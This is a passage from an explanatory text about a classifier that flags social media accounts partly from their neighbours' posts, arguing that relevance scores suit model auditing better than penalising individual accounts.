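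People also follow spreaders for many reasons. A journalist may be reporting on them, a fact-checker may be correcting them, and a relative may be keeping in touch. If a label rests on other people's posts, these followers can do little about it except unfollow the accounts with the highest relevance, which might change the label without changing anything they post. A moderator could also unfairly punish B for what A shared, by taking B's relevance as proof of influence.

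It is reasonable to use neighbours to decide which accounts a person reviews first, but the reviewer should then look at what each account itself posted. Penalising A because of B's relevance would punish it for a statistical resemblance.

Explanations are better suited to auditing the model, because an audit needs only the claim that the model used certain data. A misleading explanation would also do less harm in an audit, since it would waste some of the developers' time but would not cause anyone to lose an account. An auditor could take accounts that reviewers have already checked and measure how much of the positive relevance came from other accounts. If it was 80 percent for accounts the model had wrongly flagged and 40 percent for those it had correctly flagged, information from other accounts would be a likely source of the errors. The developers could then retrain the model with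 less of that information and see whether the errors fell. The auditor could also compare groups, such as people who debunk false stories and people who spread them.
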